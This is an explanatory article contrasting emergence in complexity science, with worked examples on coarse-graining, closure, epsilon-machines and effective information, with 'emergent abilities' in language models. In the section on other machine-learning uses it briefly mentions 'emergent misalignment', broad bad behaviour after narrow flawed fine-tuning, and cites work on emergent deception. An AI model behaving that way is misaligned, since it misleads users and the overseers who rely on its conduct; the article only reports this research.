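# Emergence in complexity science and "emergent abilities" in language models

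## What the word "emergence" means in two fields

Emergence occurs when a system of many parts has properties that the parts themselves do not have. Philosophers and scientists have used the term since the nineteenth century, and it is now central to complexity science, which studies systems of many interacting parts, such as fluids, ant colonies, brains and economies. Since about 2021, machine-learning researchers have used it too, mostly for abilities that appear suddenly and unexpectedly as language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) grow larger.

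Flowing water illustrates the older meaning. A molecular simulation has to track the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics treats the water as a continuous substance with a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure, and an engineer can predict the flow through a pipe from those alone. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) treat this kind of simplification as the minimum requirement for any claim of emergence.

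The usual example of the newer meaning is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives results on such sums for versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had no reason to expect 80%.

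In complexity science, a system shows emergence when a reduced, large-scale description of it still predicts its behaviour without the small-scale details. By contrast, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A sharp rise in a model's score over a small increase in scale should have a name that doesn't imply an explanation, such as "capability jump".

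The two meanings of emergence differ in how they relate to prediction. Emergence makes a fluid easier to predict, because a few quantities replace an enormous number of them. An emergent ability in a language model is one that people failed to predict, at least by the obvious method. These meanings are compatible because they involve different kinds of prediction. A physicist predicts a system's later state from its present large-scale state, while a machine-learning researcher predicts a large model's score from the scores of small ones.

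The two meanings also differ over suddenness. Krakauer and colleagues do not require an abrupt change for emergence, and Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense. However, complexity scientists do not all agree on that older sense. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning a property of the whole that the parts lack, and lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features that often accompany it. The language-model usage fits this looser standard fairly well, and McKenzie accepts it as a case of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues, who require a reduced description, mostly do not accept it.

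### How language models work

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters. Developers give the parameters random values and then train the network on a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how the network learns and discover afterwards what it can do.

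Pre-training loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. For a single token the usual measure is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half costs the model 0.69, a probability of one eighth costs it 2.08, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the mean:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

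Loss falls so smoothly as scale grows that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Parameters, data and computation usually increase together, but not always. Wei and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher but used a similar amount of training computation.

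According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a model's loss correlates with how useful it is on average but mostly does not predict when a specific skill will appear. A low loss doesn't show whether a model can add, for example, so researchers test specific skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They judge a score by how far it is from the result of blind guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

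Few-shot prompting is one way to test a pre-trained model on a benchmark. Testers place a few solved examples in the model's input, followed by the new question, without changing the model's parameters. The ability to use such examples is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parameters by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. GPT-3's addition scores came from prompting.

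### From Lewes to Hopfield

In *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), the English philosopher George Henry Lewes divided effects into resultants and emergents. A resultant is a sum or difference of its causes, and each cause can be traced in it. For example, a planet's orbit combines motion along a tangent with motion towards the sun. An emergent is produced by unlike things acting together, and those things are not visible in it. Water resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen, and nobody in 1875 could trace the steps by which the two gases become a liquid. Lewes thought that a mathematical formula might one day describe the process, but wrote that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". He therefore used the term for effects that nobody could yet explain, and it could stop applying once someone explained them. The machine-learning usage of 2022 is closer to Lewes in this respect than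 the usage in complexity science is.

McKenzie recounts that British philosophers took up the word "emergence" in debates about consciousness and evolution. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), the text that physicists usually cite, does not contain the word. McKenzie dates Anderson's first use of it in print to 1981, after invitations to speak to biologists who liked the essay.

Anderson argued against the belief that only the study of elementary laws is fundamental science. He accepted reductionism, the thesis that everything obeys the same basic laws, but rejected what he called constructionism, the further thesis that someone who knows those laws could rebuild the world from them. The behaviour of a large aggregate does not follow by "simple extrapolation" from the properties of a few particles. The things chemists study obey the laws of physics, and the things psychologists study obey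 the laws of physiology, but scientists need new laws and concepts at each level, and finding them takes as much inspiration as it did at the level below.

The physics behind this is broken symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither side, and the nitrogen tunnels back and forth about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule's stationary state is an equal mixture of both orientations. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never turns into its mirror image. No thermal or quantum force could reverse the whole arrangement of a crystal within the age of the universe. The laws are still symmetric, but their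 symmetry is no longer a useful guide to such an object, so a physicist has to describe the asymmetric state it is actually in.

That series is gradual. The change becomes mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, where it is a phase transition. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale organisation as a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. They had not foreseen the whole from its parts, but they eventually found a good theory of it.

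The physicist John Hopfield applied the word to neural networks in 1982, in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. According to McKenzie, Hopfield borrowed from the physics of magnets, including Anderson's work on disordered magnets. Each neuron in the model either fires or does not, much as an atomic magnet points up or down, and training on a set of patterns determines how strongly each neuron influences every other. When the network receives a damaged version of a stored pattern, it settles into the original, although nobody programmed this error correction and no single neuron holds a memory.

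Physicists later worked out when recall succeeds. A network of N neurons can store about 0.14N patterns, and beyond that it produces spurious memories. Whether recall works depends on the ratio of patterns to neurons and on the level of noise, so one can predict it from those two quantities without knowing every connection. The first "emergent abilities" of neural networks therefore had the kind of reduced description that complexity scientists ask for.

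### How the word passed into machine learning

The recent usage did not at first draw on Anderson. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues used "emergence" for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In their history of the field, the way of doing a task emerges from examples in machine learning, the features that a network uses emerge in deep learning, and in-context learning emerges in the largest models. They do mention size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and nobody had trained it for in-context learning or anticipated that it would have this ability. But their definition does not require a model to get larger or its abilities to improve suddenly.

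Jacob Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that this definition better described a self-organising system. He instead defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, which he labelled "More Is Different" and illustrated with melting ice. Steinhardt kept Anderson's idea that changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality, but left out the levels of science, each with its own laws, which were the point of Anderson's essay.

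In a second post, *Future ML Systems will be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt named Anderson's essay as the starting point. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. The benefits of specialisation, for instance, are emergent but grow more or less continuously. Steinhardt dropped this distinction in a later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, where he called emergent properties "by nature discontinuous".

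Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, focused on unpredictability. They contrasted the smooth fall of the loss with abrupt gains on particular tasks. Their explanation is statistical and does not draw on Anderson. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. Their interest was practical, because harmful abilities might also appear unpredictably.

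Wei and colleagues recombined the ideas that Steinhardt had kept separate in January. They took their general definition from his second post, traced it to Anderson, and narrowed it to abilities that small models lack and large models have. They also wrote that, on a graph, performance stays near random up to a threshold of scale and then rises well above random, which they called a phase transition. CSET points out that the one-sentence definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper relies on both.

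Wei and colleagues keep Anderson's word "extrapolation" but apply it to something different. Anderson doubted that anyone could extrapolate from a few particles to a large body made of such particles. Wei and colleagues doubt that anyone can extrapolate from the scores of small models to the score of a large one. A small model is a separate system of the same type, not a part of the large model, so their usage leaves out the relation between parts and whole that the older concept is about.

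The constructive half of Anderson's essay was also lost. He argued that each new level has laws that scientists can find and use. Krakauer and colleagues complain that nearly all discussions of emergence in language models have lost this argument, and the definitions support their complaint, since none includes large-scale variables or laws that govern them. The definitions' other elements, surprise and sharp change, do appear in the essay. Anderson wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays its new symmetry, and he closed with Marx on quantitative differences that become qualitative ones.

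### Other uses in machine learning

In machine learning, "emergence" mainly refers to jumps in ability with scale, but the word has several other uses. In the broadest, which is close to that of Bommasani and colleagues, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues find the word used this way for a grasp of numbers, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning. Berti and colleagues describe a related use, in which "emergent" covers whatever a model learns implicitly from next-token prediction and then shows when prompted.

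This use is too broad because it excludes almost nothing. Developers train a language model to predict text and very little else, so on CSET's reading every ability and internal property of a neural network is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues prefer to call most of these cases "learning". They argue that a trained system differs from a crystal because training adjusts each component individually towards a target, whereas nobody designed or selected a quartz crystal for its electrical response to pressure.

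Researchers also apply the word to what forms inside a network. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of features that emerge when a network trains on raw pixels, and others have written of emergent "world models", internal representations of the situation that a text describes. These internal structures are the right place to test for emergence in the complexity-science sense, because a reduced description of a network would have to refer to its internal organisation. But finding a representation would not be enough to show emergence in that sense. Researchers would also have to be able to use it to predict what the network does without using the underlying parameters.

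"Emergence" can also describe changes that come from training rather than size. Steinhardt's second post includes "grokking", in which a network that has already memorised its training examples begins to solve new ones after much longer training. More recently, "emergent misalignment" refers to broad bad behaviour in a model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. The surprise in that case is how far the effect spreads.

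Finally, when many copies of a language model exchange messages, they can form shared conventions that nobody prescribed. Berti and colleagues also report cases in which a minority shifts the whole population. This group behaviour is machine learning's closest parallel to the ant colonies and markets studied in complexity science, with separate agents as the parts and the population as the whole.

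## Emergence as a simpler description that still predicts

A complete description of a litre of air, called a microstate, would list the position and velocity of more than 10²² molecules. A macro variable, such as temperature, summarises the microstate, and a coarse-graining is the rule for calculating it from the microstate. The rule gives many microstates the same value. For example, an enormous number of molecular arrangements have a temperature of 20°C, and a thermometer cannot distinguish between them.

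Most summaries can't take the place of the microstate in predictions, as emergence in the complexity-science sense requires.

### From molecules to fluids

To coarse-grain a fluid, a physicist divides it into regions much smaller than the pipe but large enough to hold very many molecules. In each region, mass divided by volume gives the density, the average velocity gives the flow, and the molecules' motion relative to that average gives the temperature and pressure.

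The next step is to find an effective theory, a set of rules that uses only macro variables and predicts their future values well enough within some range of conditions. For example, the equations of fluid dynamics use a fluid's density, flow and pressure at one moment to predict their values at the next. They stop working when a gas is so thin that each region contains only a few molecules.

Whether a simpler description still predicts depends on which information it keeps. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give the example of the Earth's orbit. An astronomer can ignore nearly everything about the Earth's particles and still predict its path from the position and momentum of its centre of mass, together with those of the other bodies in the solar system. An astronomer who kept every particle's position but none of the momenta would have far more information,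 yet could not predict the Earth's next position.

Effective theories work because many details of the parts make no difference to the whole, which physicists call universality. As McKenzie points out, this also means that we can learn little about what lies underneath from a successful large-scale theory. For a gas of weakly interacting atoms, physicists get the same relation between pressure, volume and temperature whether they treat the atoms as classical or quantum particles. The theory of elasticity works very well even though it treats solids, which consist of atoms, as continuous.

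### Carroll and Parola's condition

Carroll, a physicist and philosopher, and Parola turn the idea into a test. They take a theory to be a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. Let *a* be a microstate, E_micro the detailed rule, E_macro the large-scale rule, and Φ the coarse-graining. There are two ways to get from the present microstate to a future macrostate. One can run the detailed system forward and then summarise the result, or summarise first and run the summary forward. The large-scale theory emerges from the detailed one if both routes give the same answer:

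Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

The equation has to hold only for microstates within the theory's range of application, and it can hold approximately if one can say how large the error is. But Φ has to stay the same over time. Otherwise one could choose a new way of summarising at every step to make the answers agree, and any system would satisfy the equation.

A system with three states is small enough to check by hand. At each step it moves at random, with these probabilities:

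| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose an observer's instrument shows both A and B as X. A and B behave quite differently, since A usually leads to B and B most often leads back to A, but the chance of moving to C is 0.2 from either of them. From C, the chance of entering X is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. These two probabilities, 0.2 for leaving X and 0.4 for entering it, give the observer a complete two-state theory of X and C.

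Both routes agree over longer periods too. In the two-state theory, the chance of being in C two steps after being in X is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. The full table also gives 0.28, whether the system started in A or in B. In the long run, moves out of X must balance moves into it, so x, the share of time the system spends in X, satisfies 0.2x = 0.4(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3.

Someone who could see A and B separately would predict the sequence of Xs and Cs no better than this observer does. This property is called closure. A macro description is closed if adding small-scale detail to its own past does not improve predictions of its future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares closed descriptions to software. When a program runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons do in the transistors.

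If the row for B is changed to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the chance of leaving X is still 0.2 from A but is 0.6 from B, so no single number describes both. A two-state theory that uses the long-run average, 0.43, gives the correct share of time in X, 48%, but the wrong probabilities for individual steps. When the system has just entered X from C, it is in A with probability 0.75, so its chance of leaving at the next step is only 0.30. If it stays, it is now probably in B, and the chance of leaving rises to 0.54. The observer therefore has to keep track of how long the system has been in X. Even with a perfect record of Xs and Cs, the observer would predict less accurately than someone who could see whether the state was A or B.

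Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, note that when one coarsens a system whose present state is enough to predict its future, the summary generally loses that property. Their remedy is to add variables to the summary until its present state is again enough to predict its future. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field seems to depend on the fields it has been in before, but a physicist who records the present magnetisation as well as the present field no longer needs that history. In the three-state system, the obvious repair is to split X into A and B again, which undoes the simplification.

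### Weak and strong emergence

Carroll and Parola sort emergence into four types. Type 0, or featureless emergence, requires only that the two routes agree, and the system need not have separate parts. Their example is classical mechanics emerging from quantum mechanics. The quantum state of several particles is generally a single function that does not split into one piece per particle. But if the particles are heavy, well localised and barely entangled with each other, their average positions and momenta approximately obey Newton's laws.

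In Type 1, or local emergence, both levels have parts, and each large part consists of a particular collection of small ones. Examples include fluids, the Earth's orbit and a standard treatment of the Ising model. The model is a grid of atomic magnets that point up or down and influence their neighbours, and the treatment replaces each square block of magnets with its average. Carroll and Parola divide this type by how long a computer program must be to carry out the coarse-graining. They call the emergence direct when a short program is enough, as with the density of a fluid, which a short formula gives. They call it incompressible when the program needs something close to an explicit list assigning each microstate to a macrostate.

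Their example of an incompressible map comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, cycles through four shapes and moves one cell diagonally each cycle. Listing those shapes is about the shortest way to define a glider.

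In type 2, or nonlocal emergence, the microstate still determines the large-scale variables, but some of them depend on parts scattered across the whole system. A person's mental state may correspond to a state of the whole brain but not to any local group of neurons, and a treaty can affect how countries behave although no particular collection of particles is the treaty. In type 3, or augmented emergence, the large-scale theory contains extra variables that the microstate does not determine, so the same microstate can go with several macrostates. These variables would have an effect only where very many parts come together, and experiments on a few particles would miss them. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to think that such variables exist.

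They count the first three types as weak emergence, because the microstate fixes everything, and augmented emergence as roughly what philosophers call strong emergence. But philosophers have defined weak emergence in more than one way. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a macrostate as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to work through the steps, because the requirement does not depend on how much people know or how much computing power they have.

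Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, which grows irregularly and emits gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and it stops growing after 1,103 steps. By contrast, after watching a glider on an empty grid for four steps, one can predict where it will be after four million.

Complexity scientists commonly call both ideas emergence, but a system can therefore easily satisfy Bedau's definition without Carroll and Parola's condition, or the reverse. The glider is the better example for a definition based on reduced descriptions, because it has a simple large-scale rule that makes a long simulation unnecessary. The R pentomino needs a simulation because nobody has such a rule for it.

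In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truth about it, even in principle, from truths at the lower level. He returned to the distinction in a 2006 book chapter, *Strong and weak emergence*. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. He expects the facts of chemistry, biology and economics to follow in principle from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness.

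Many scientists and philosophers reject strong emergence. Bedau described one version, in which the emergent property acts directly on the parts, as "uncomfortably like magic". He also found that its defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about 25 years old, by two authors, which suggested that the field was not very active. Carroll and Parola present a dilemma for strong emergence. A theory of the parts makes predictions about what many parts will do together. If those predictions are right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the theory, and if they are wrong, the theory was incomplete to begin with. They propose augmented emergence as a way out, since a theory could be accurate for small numbers of parts and not apply to large ones.

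The dilemma doesn't address Chalmers's main argument, however, which is about experience rather than behaviour. He allows that consciousness might be a new quality with no effect on how particles move, in which case physics could predict every motion correctly and still leave out consciousness. The reduced-description sense of emergence doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a fluid has a simpler description that predicts its flow even if every fact about it follows from facts about molecules.

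### Why jumps and surprises are not part of the definition

Carroll and Parola's equation includes no threshold or observer. The two-state summary in the example above is a valid reduced description, even though the system did not grow or change abruptly and is not surprising. The summary can also lose accuracy gradually, as it does when the chance of leaving X from B is raised in small steps from 0.2 to 0.6.

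Carroll and Parola deliberately leave surprise out of their account of emergence. What surprises one person may not surprise another, and a property that seems impossible to derive may be one that nobody has derived yet. In their view, surprise comes partly from the complexity of the coarse-graining, because behaviour that needs an incompressible map is hard to foresee. The map's complexity doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised.

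The history of physics supports the view that a state of matter can be emergent even if someone predicted it. McKenzie notes that experimenters discovered most new states of matter before any theorist had predicted them. But theorists did predict Bose–Einstein condensation in dilute gases, in which a large number of atoms share a single quantum state, and topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surfaces. It would be odd to call these states less emergent than superconductivity, which experimenters found first, just because theorists predicted them.

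Phase transitions are the main reason people associate emergence with jumps. In a hot piece of iron, the atomic magnets point in all directions and cancel out. Below a critical temperature they line up, and the iron as a whole becomes magnetic. Physicists call the overall magnetisation the order parameter, because it is zero in the disordered phase and non-zero in the ordered one. In some transitions the order parameter grows continuously from zero, and only the rates at which it and other quantities change with temperature shift abruptly. In others, such as boiling, a quantity like density jumps.

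Under this definition, a phase transition is a special case of emergence. A good large-scale description of the iron needs an extra variable on only one side of the critical temperature, so a small change across that temperature changes which simpler description works. Krakauer and colleagues therefore list phase transitions among several conditions that can support a claim of emergence.

A jump is neither sufficient nor necessary for emergence. Water's density falls sharply when it boils, but McKenzie sees no qualitative difference between a liquid and a gas, only a difference in density. The right sequence of pressures and temperatures can turn either into the other without a jump. Some materials, including glasses, acquire new properties smoothly as they cool.

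### Hard to predict in detail, easy in summary

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural systems are computationally irreducible. To find the state of such a system after a million steps, one has to compute every step or do an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram thought this was why scientists have trouble with complex systems. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) replied that scientists rarely want every detail, and tested whether summaries of such systems are easier to predict.

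They used the simplest cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N and assigned a colour to each possible block. They then ran the original rule for N steps and checked whether the new colour of a block depended only on the earlier colours of that block and its two neighbours. If two arrangements with the same block colours ever led to different block colours, the attempt failed, and they tried another assignment or another N. Carroll and Parola later used the same condition but did not require exact agreement. Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were four rules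 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged, and they suspected that more computing power would have let them succeed with those too.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Solid black regions therefore shrink at a constant rate until they disappear, however messy the fine pattern around them is. A small change to the starting row can keep spreading through the fine pattern without limit, but if it doesn't change the colour of any block at the start, it won't change the colour of any block later.

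Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. A black cell is a car, and it moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and obtained an automaton with three colours, which stand for no cars, one car and two cars. This automaton shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed, without following individual cars.

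The most extreme case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet it reduces to rule 0, in which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. This works because rule 110 never produces a certain sequence of five cells, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. If one colours a block black when it contains that sequence and white otherwise, all the blocks are white from then on. The prediction is correct but almost worthless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that it is trivial. They found a somewhat better case in a 14-state automaton that is equally powerful. One of its summaries has four colours and a rule that copies each cell. This summary tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything more complicated.

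These results weaken the case for concluding that a system is unpredictable just because nobody can predict it in detail. But the predictable part may not be the part people care about. The traffic summary would help someone who wanted to know about jams, but not someone who wanted to know when a particular car would arrive.

### Objections to the definition

In graduate-school notes included in his 2002 text, Chalmers concluded that emergence is "a psychological property". He wrote that people call a property emergent partly because it interests them and partly because they find it hard to deduce. This is a good objection to definitions based on novelty or surprise, but a weaker one to a definition based on prediction. Shalizi and Moore distinguish two things that the objection conflates. Observers choose which quantities to measure, but whether those quantities predict their own future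 depends on the system. If macro variables reflected only human ignorance, they point out, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. Likewise, in the altered three-state system, changing the observer's interests will not return the chance of leaving X from B to 0.2.

The choice of macro variables is not unique. One can describe the same fluid by averages over the whole of it or by local densities, and both descriptions work. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a second summary of rule 146, with blocks of six cells and 62 colours, which merges only a few of the 64 possible blocks and keeps far more detail than rule 128 does. Rosas and colleagues show that valid descriptions of one system can form a nested hierarchy, with coarser ones inside finer ones. One must therefore specify what to predict before asking for a system's emergent level. There is much less freedom after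 that, because Shalizi and Moore show that for any given set of measurements there is a single coarsest set of states that predicts them as well as possible.

A more serious worry is that almost everything might count as emergent. Almost everything does under the loosest definition, which requires only a property that the parts lack. Fromm says in *Types and Forms of Emergence* that introductory textbooks commonly use this definition. Chalmers observes that file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties by this standard. Fromm also concedes that the pressure of a gas, which meets the definition, can "barely be called emergence". Requiring a summary that predicts is much stricter, because most ways of discarding information ruin prediction.

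But it is not strict enough to exclude trivial cases. Shalizi and Moore mention the most trivial, in which every microstate belongs to a single macrostate, so the prediction that the system will stay in that macrostate is always correct. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is only slightly more informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments also suggest that nearly every cellular automaton has some valid summary if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but one small rule generates all of it, so it contains many regularities that a summary can use. They have numerical evidence but no proof, and many of the summaries they counted are trivial.

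Passing the test is therefore a minimum, and how interesting a claim of emergence is depends on its variables. Temperature and pressure are useful because engineers can use them to answer questions they have. Deciding which questions are worth answering is a matter of judgement. Anyone who says that a system shows emergence should at least be able to name the macro variables, the rule they follow and the conditions under which the rule holds, so that others can check it.

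## How emergence is measured

With Carroll and Parola's equation, a researcher can check whether a proposed summary of a system works. The equation is no help in finding a summary, and it gives no standard scale for how badly a failed one fails. Several groups have therefore built measures that give a number. Most of these use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

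H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is 1 bit if Y is a copy of a fair coin flip X, and 0 if the two are independent.

Depending on the measure, emergence is good prediction from little memory, a stronger causal link at the large scale than at the small scale, or information that no single part contains.

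### Causal states and epsilon-machines

Computational mechanics, which Crutchfield and Young introduced in 1989, starts from a record of a system's behavior over time. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two past records in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's epsilon-machine. The resulting measure, statistical complexity, is the entropy of the causal states. It is the average amount of information about the past needed to predict the future as well as possible.

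The forecast for a fair coin is the same whatever the past tosses were, so the coin has one causal state and a complexity of 0. A sequence that repeats every eight steps has eight causal states and a complexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Complexity in this sense therefore does not measure randomness, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a sequence, is highest for random sequences.

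The causal states are the single coarsest set of best-predicting states mentioned earlier. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that, leaving aside records with zero probability, any other grouping that predicts as well needs more memory.

In the system with states A, B and C, the measure also quantifies how much memory an observer saves by merging A and B into X. The full system has three causal states and a complexity of 1.58 bits. The summary has two causal states, X and C, and a complexity of 0.92 bits, and it still predicts its own future perfectly well.

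In the altered version, where B leads to C with probability 0.6, the summary requires more memory than the full record of As, Bs and Cs, even though it uses fewer symbols. The chance of leaving X changes with every further step spent there, approaching a limit without ever reaching it. Each length of stay is therefore a separate causal state, so the summary has infinitely many. Its complexity is 2.0 bits, compared with 1.47 bits for the full record.

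These proofs assume that one knows the exact probabilities of sequences of every length, that the process takes discrete values at discrete times, and that its statistics do not change. Some models come close to meeting these assumptions. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the method to rows of atomic magnets, for which one can derive the recurring causal states analytically. With measured data, one has to estimate the states, and Rosas and colleagues say that estimating large epsilon-machines is the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems.

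### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues build two machines for any summary. The first, the summary's own epsilon-machine, uses only the summary's past. The second, which they call an upsilon-machine, uses the full detailed past and groups together histories that give the same predictions for the summary's future. It therefore keeps all the small-scale differences that affect those predictions, and no others.

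They define three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure:** this is the closure described earlier, in which small-scale detail adds nothing to the prediction.
- **Causal closure:** the states of the two machines match one to one.
- **Computational closure:** each causal state of the summary is a group of causal states of the full system, so one can get the summary's machine by simplifying the machine below it.

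Informational closure also comes in degrees, measured by how many bits the extra detail would add. In the altered three-state system, it would add roughly 0.04 bits about the next step, so closure fails slightly.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the summary depends only on the system's present state, these two also imply computational closure. But a summary can have computational closure without the other two. Their example is a system with four states. From state 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. An observer who sees 1 and 2 as heads, and 3 and 4 as tails, sees a sequence of fair coin tosses. The epsilon-machine of such a sequence has a single state, and a one-state machine is a simplification of any machine, so the summary is computationally closed. Yet someone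 who can see the exact state always knows the next toss, because 1 and 3 lead to heads and 2 and 4 to tails. The exact state therefore gives one bit of information about each toss that the earlier tosses do not.

Computational closure alone is therefore too weak a criterion for emergence in the complexity-science sense. Rosas and colleagues point out that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description includes everything relevant; otherwise, it supports conclusions only about prediction.

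Their better examples are summaries that someone might want. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step the model picks a molecule at random and, with a fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed summary, because the chance that it rises or falls depends only on its current value. With 40 molecules, this replaces about a trillion arrangements with 41 values. Hopfield's memory network also has a closed summary, a list of how closely the current activity matches each stored pattern. The probabilities for the next list can be calculated from the current list without knowing which neurons are firing.

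Some closed summaries are worthless. If one component of a system is pure noise, no amount of detail helps to predict it, so a summary of only that component is closed. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing epsilon-machines. The machine for pure noise has one state, like the machine for a summary that never changes, so they class both as trivial. Two exact copies of a process have the same machine, so they count as one kind of computation.

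### Effective information

One variable can predict another without causing it. For example, swimwear sales in June could predict air-conditioner sales in July even if changing one has no effect on the other (*A primer on causal emergence*, The Intrinsic Perspective). Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, therefore base their measure on interventions.

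Effective information is calculated from a table of the probabilities of moving from each state of a system to every other. It is the mutual information between the system's current state and its next state, assuming the current state is set to each possible state equally often. It is high when each state leads reliably to one successor and different states lead to different successors. Causal emergence is any increase in effective information when moving from a detailed description of the system to a large-scale one.

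Suppose a system has four states. From 1, 2 or 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with probability one third each, and from 4 it always stays at 4. If one sets the system to each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, an uncertainty of 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for states 1, 2 and 3 and zero for state 4, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a two-state system in which each state always leads to itself, so its effective information is 1 bit. The large-scale description has 0.19 bits more because merging removes the random movement among the first three states.

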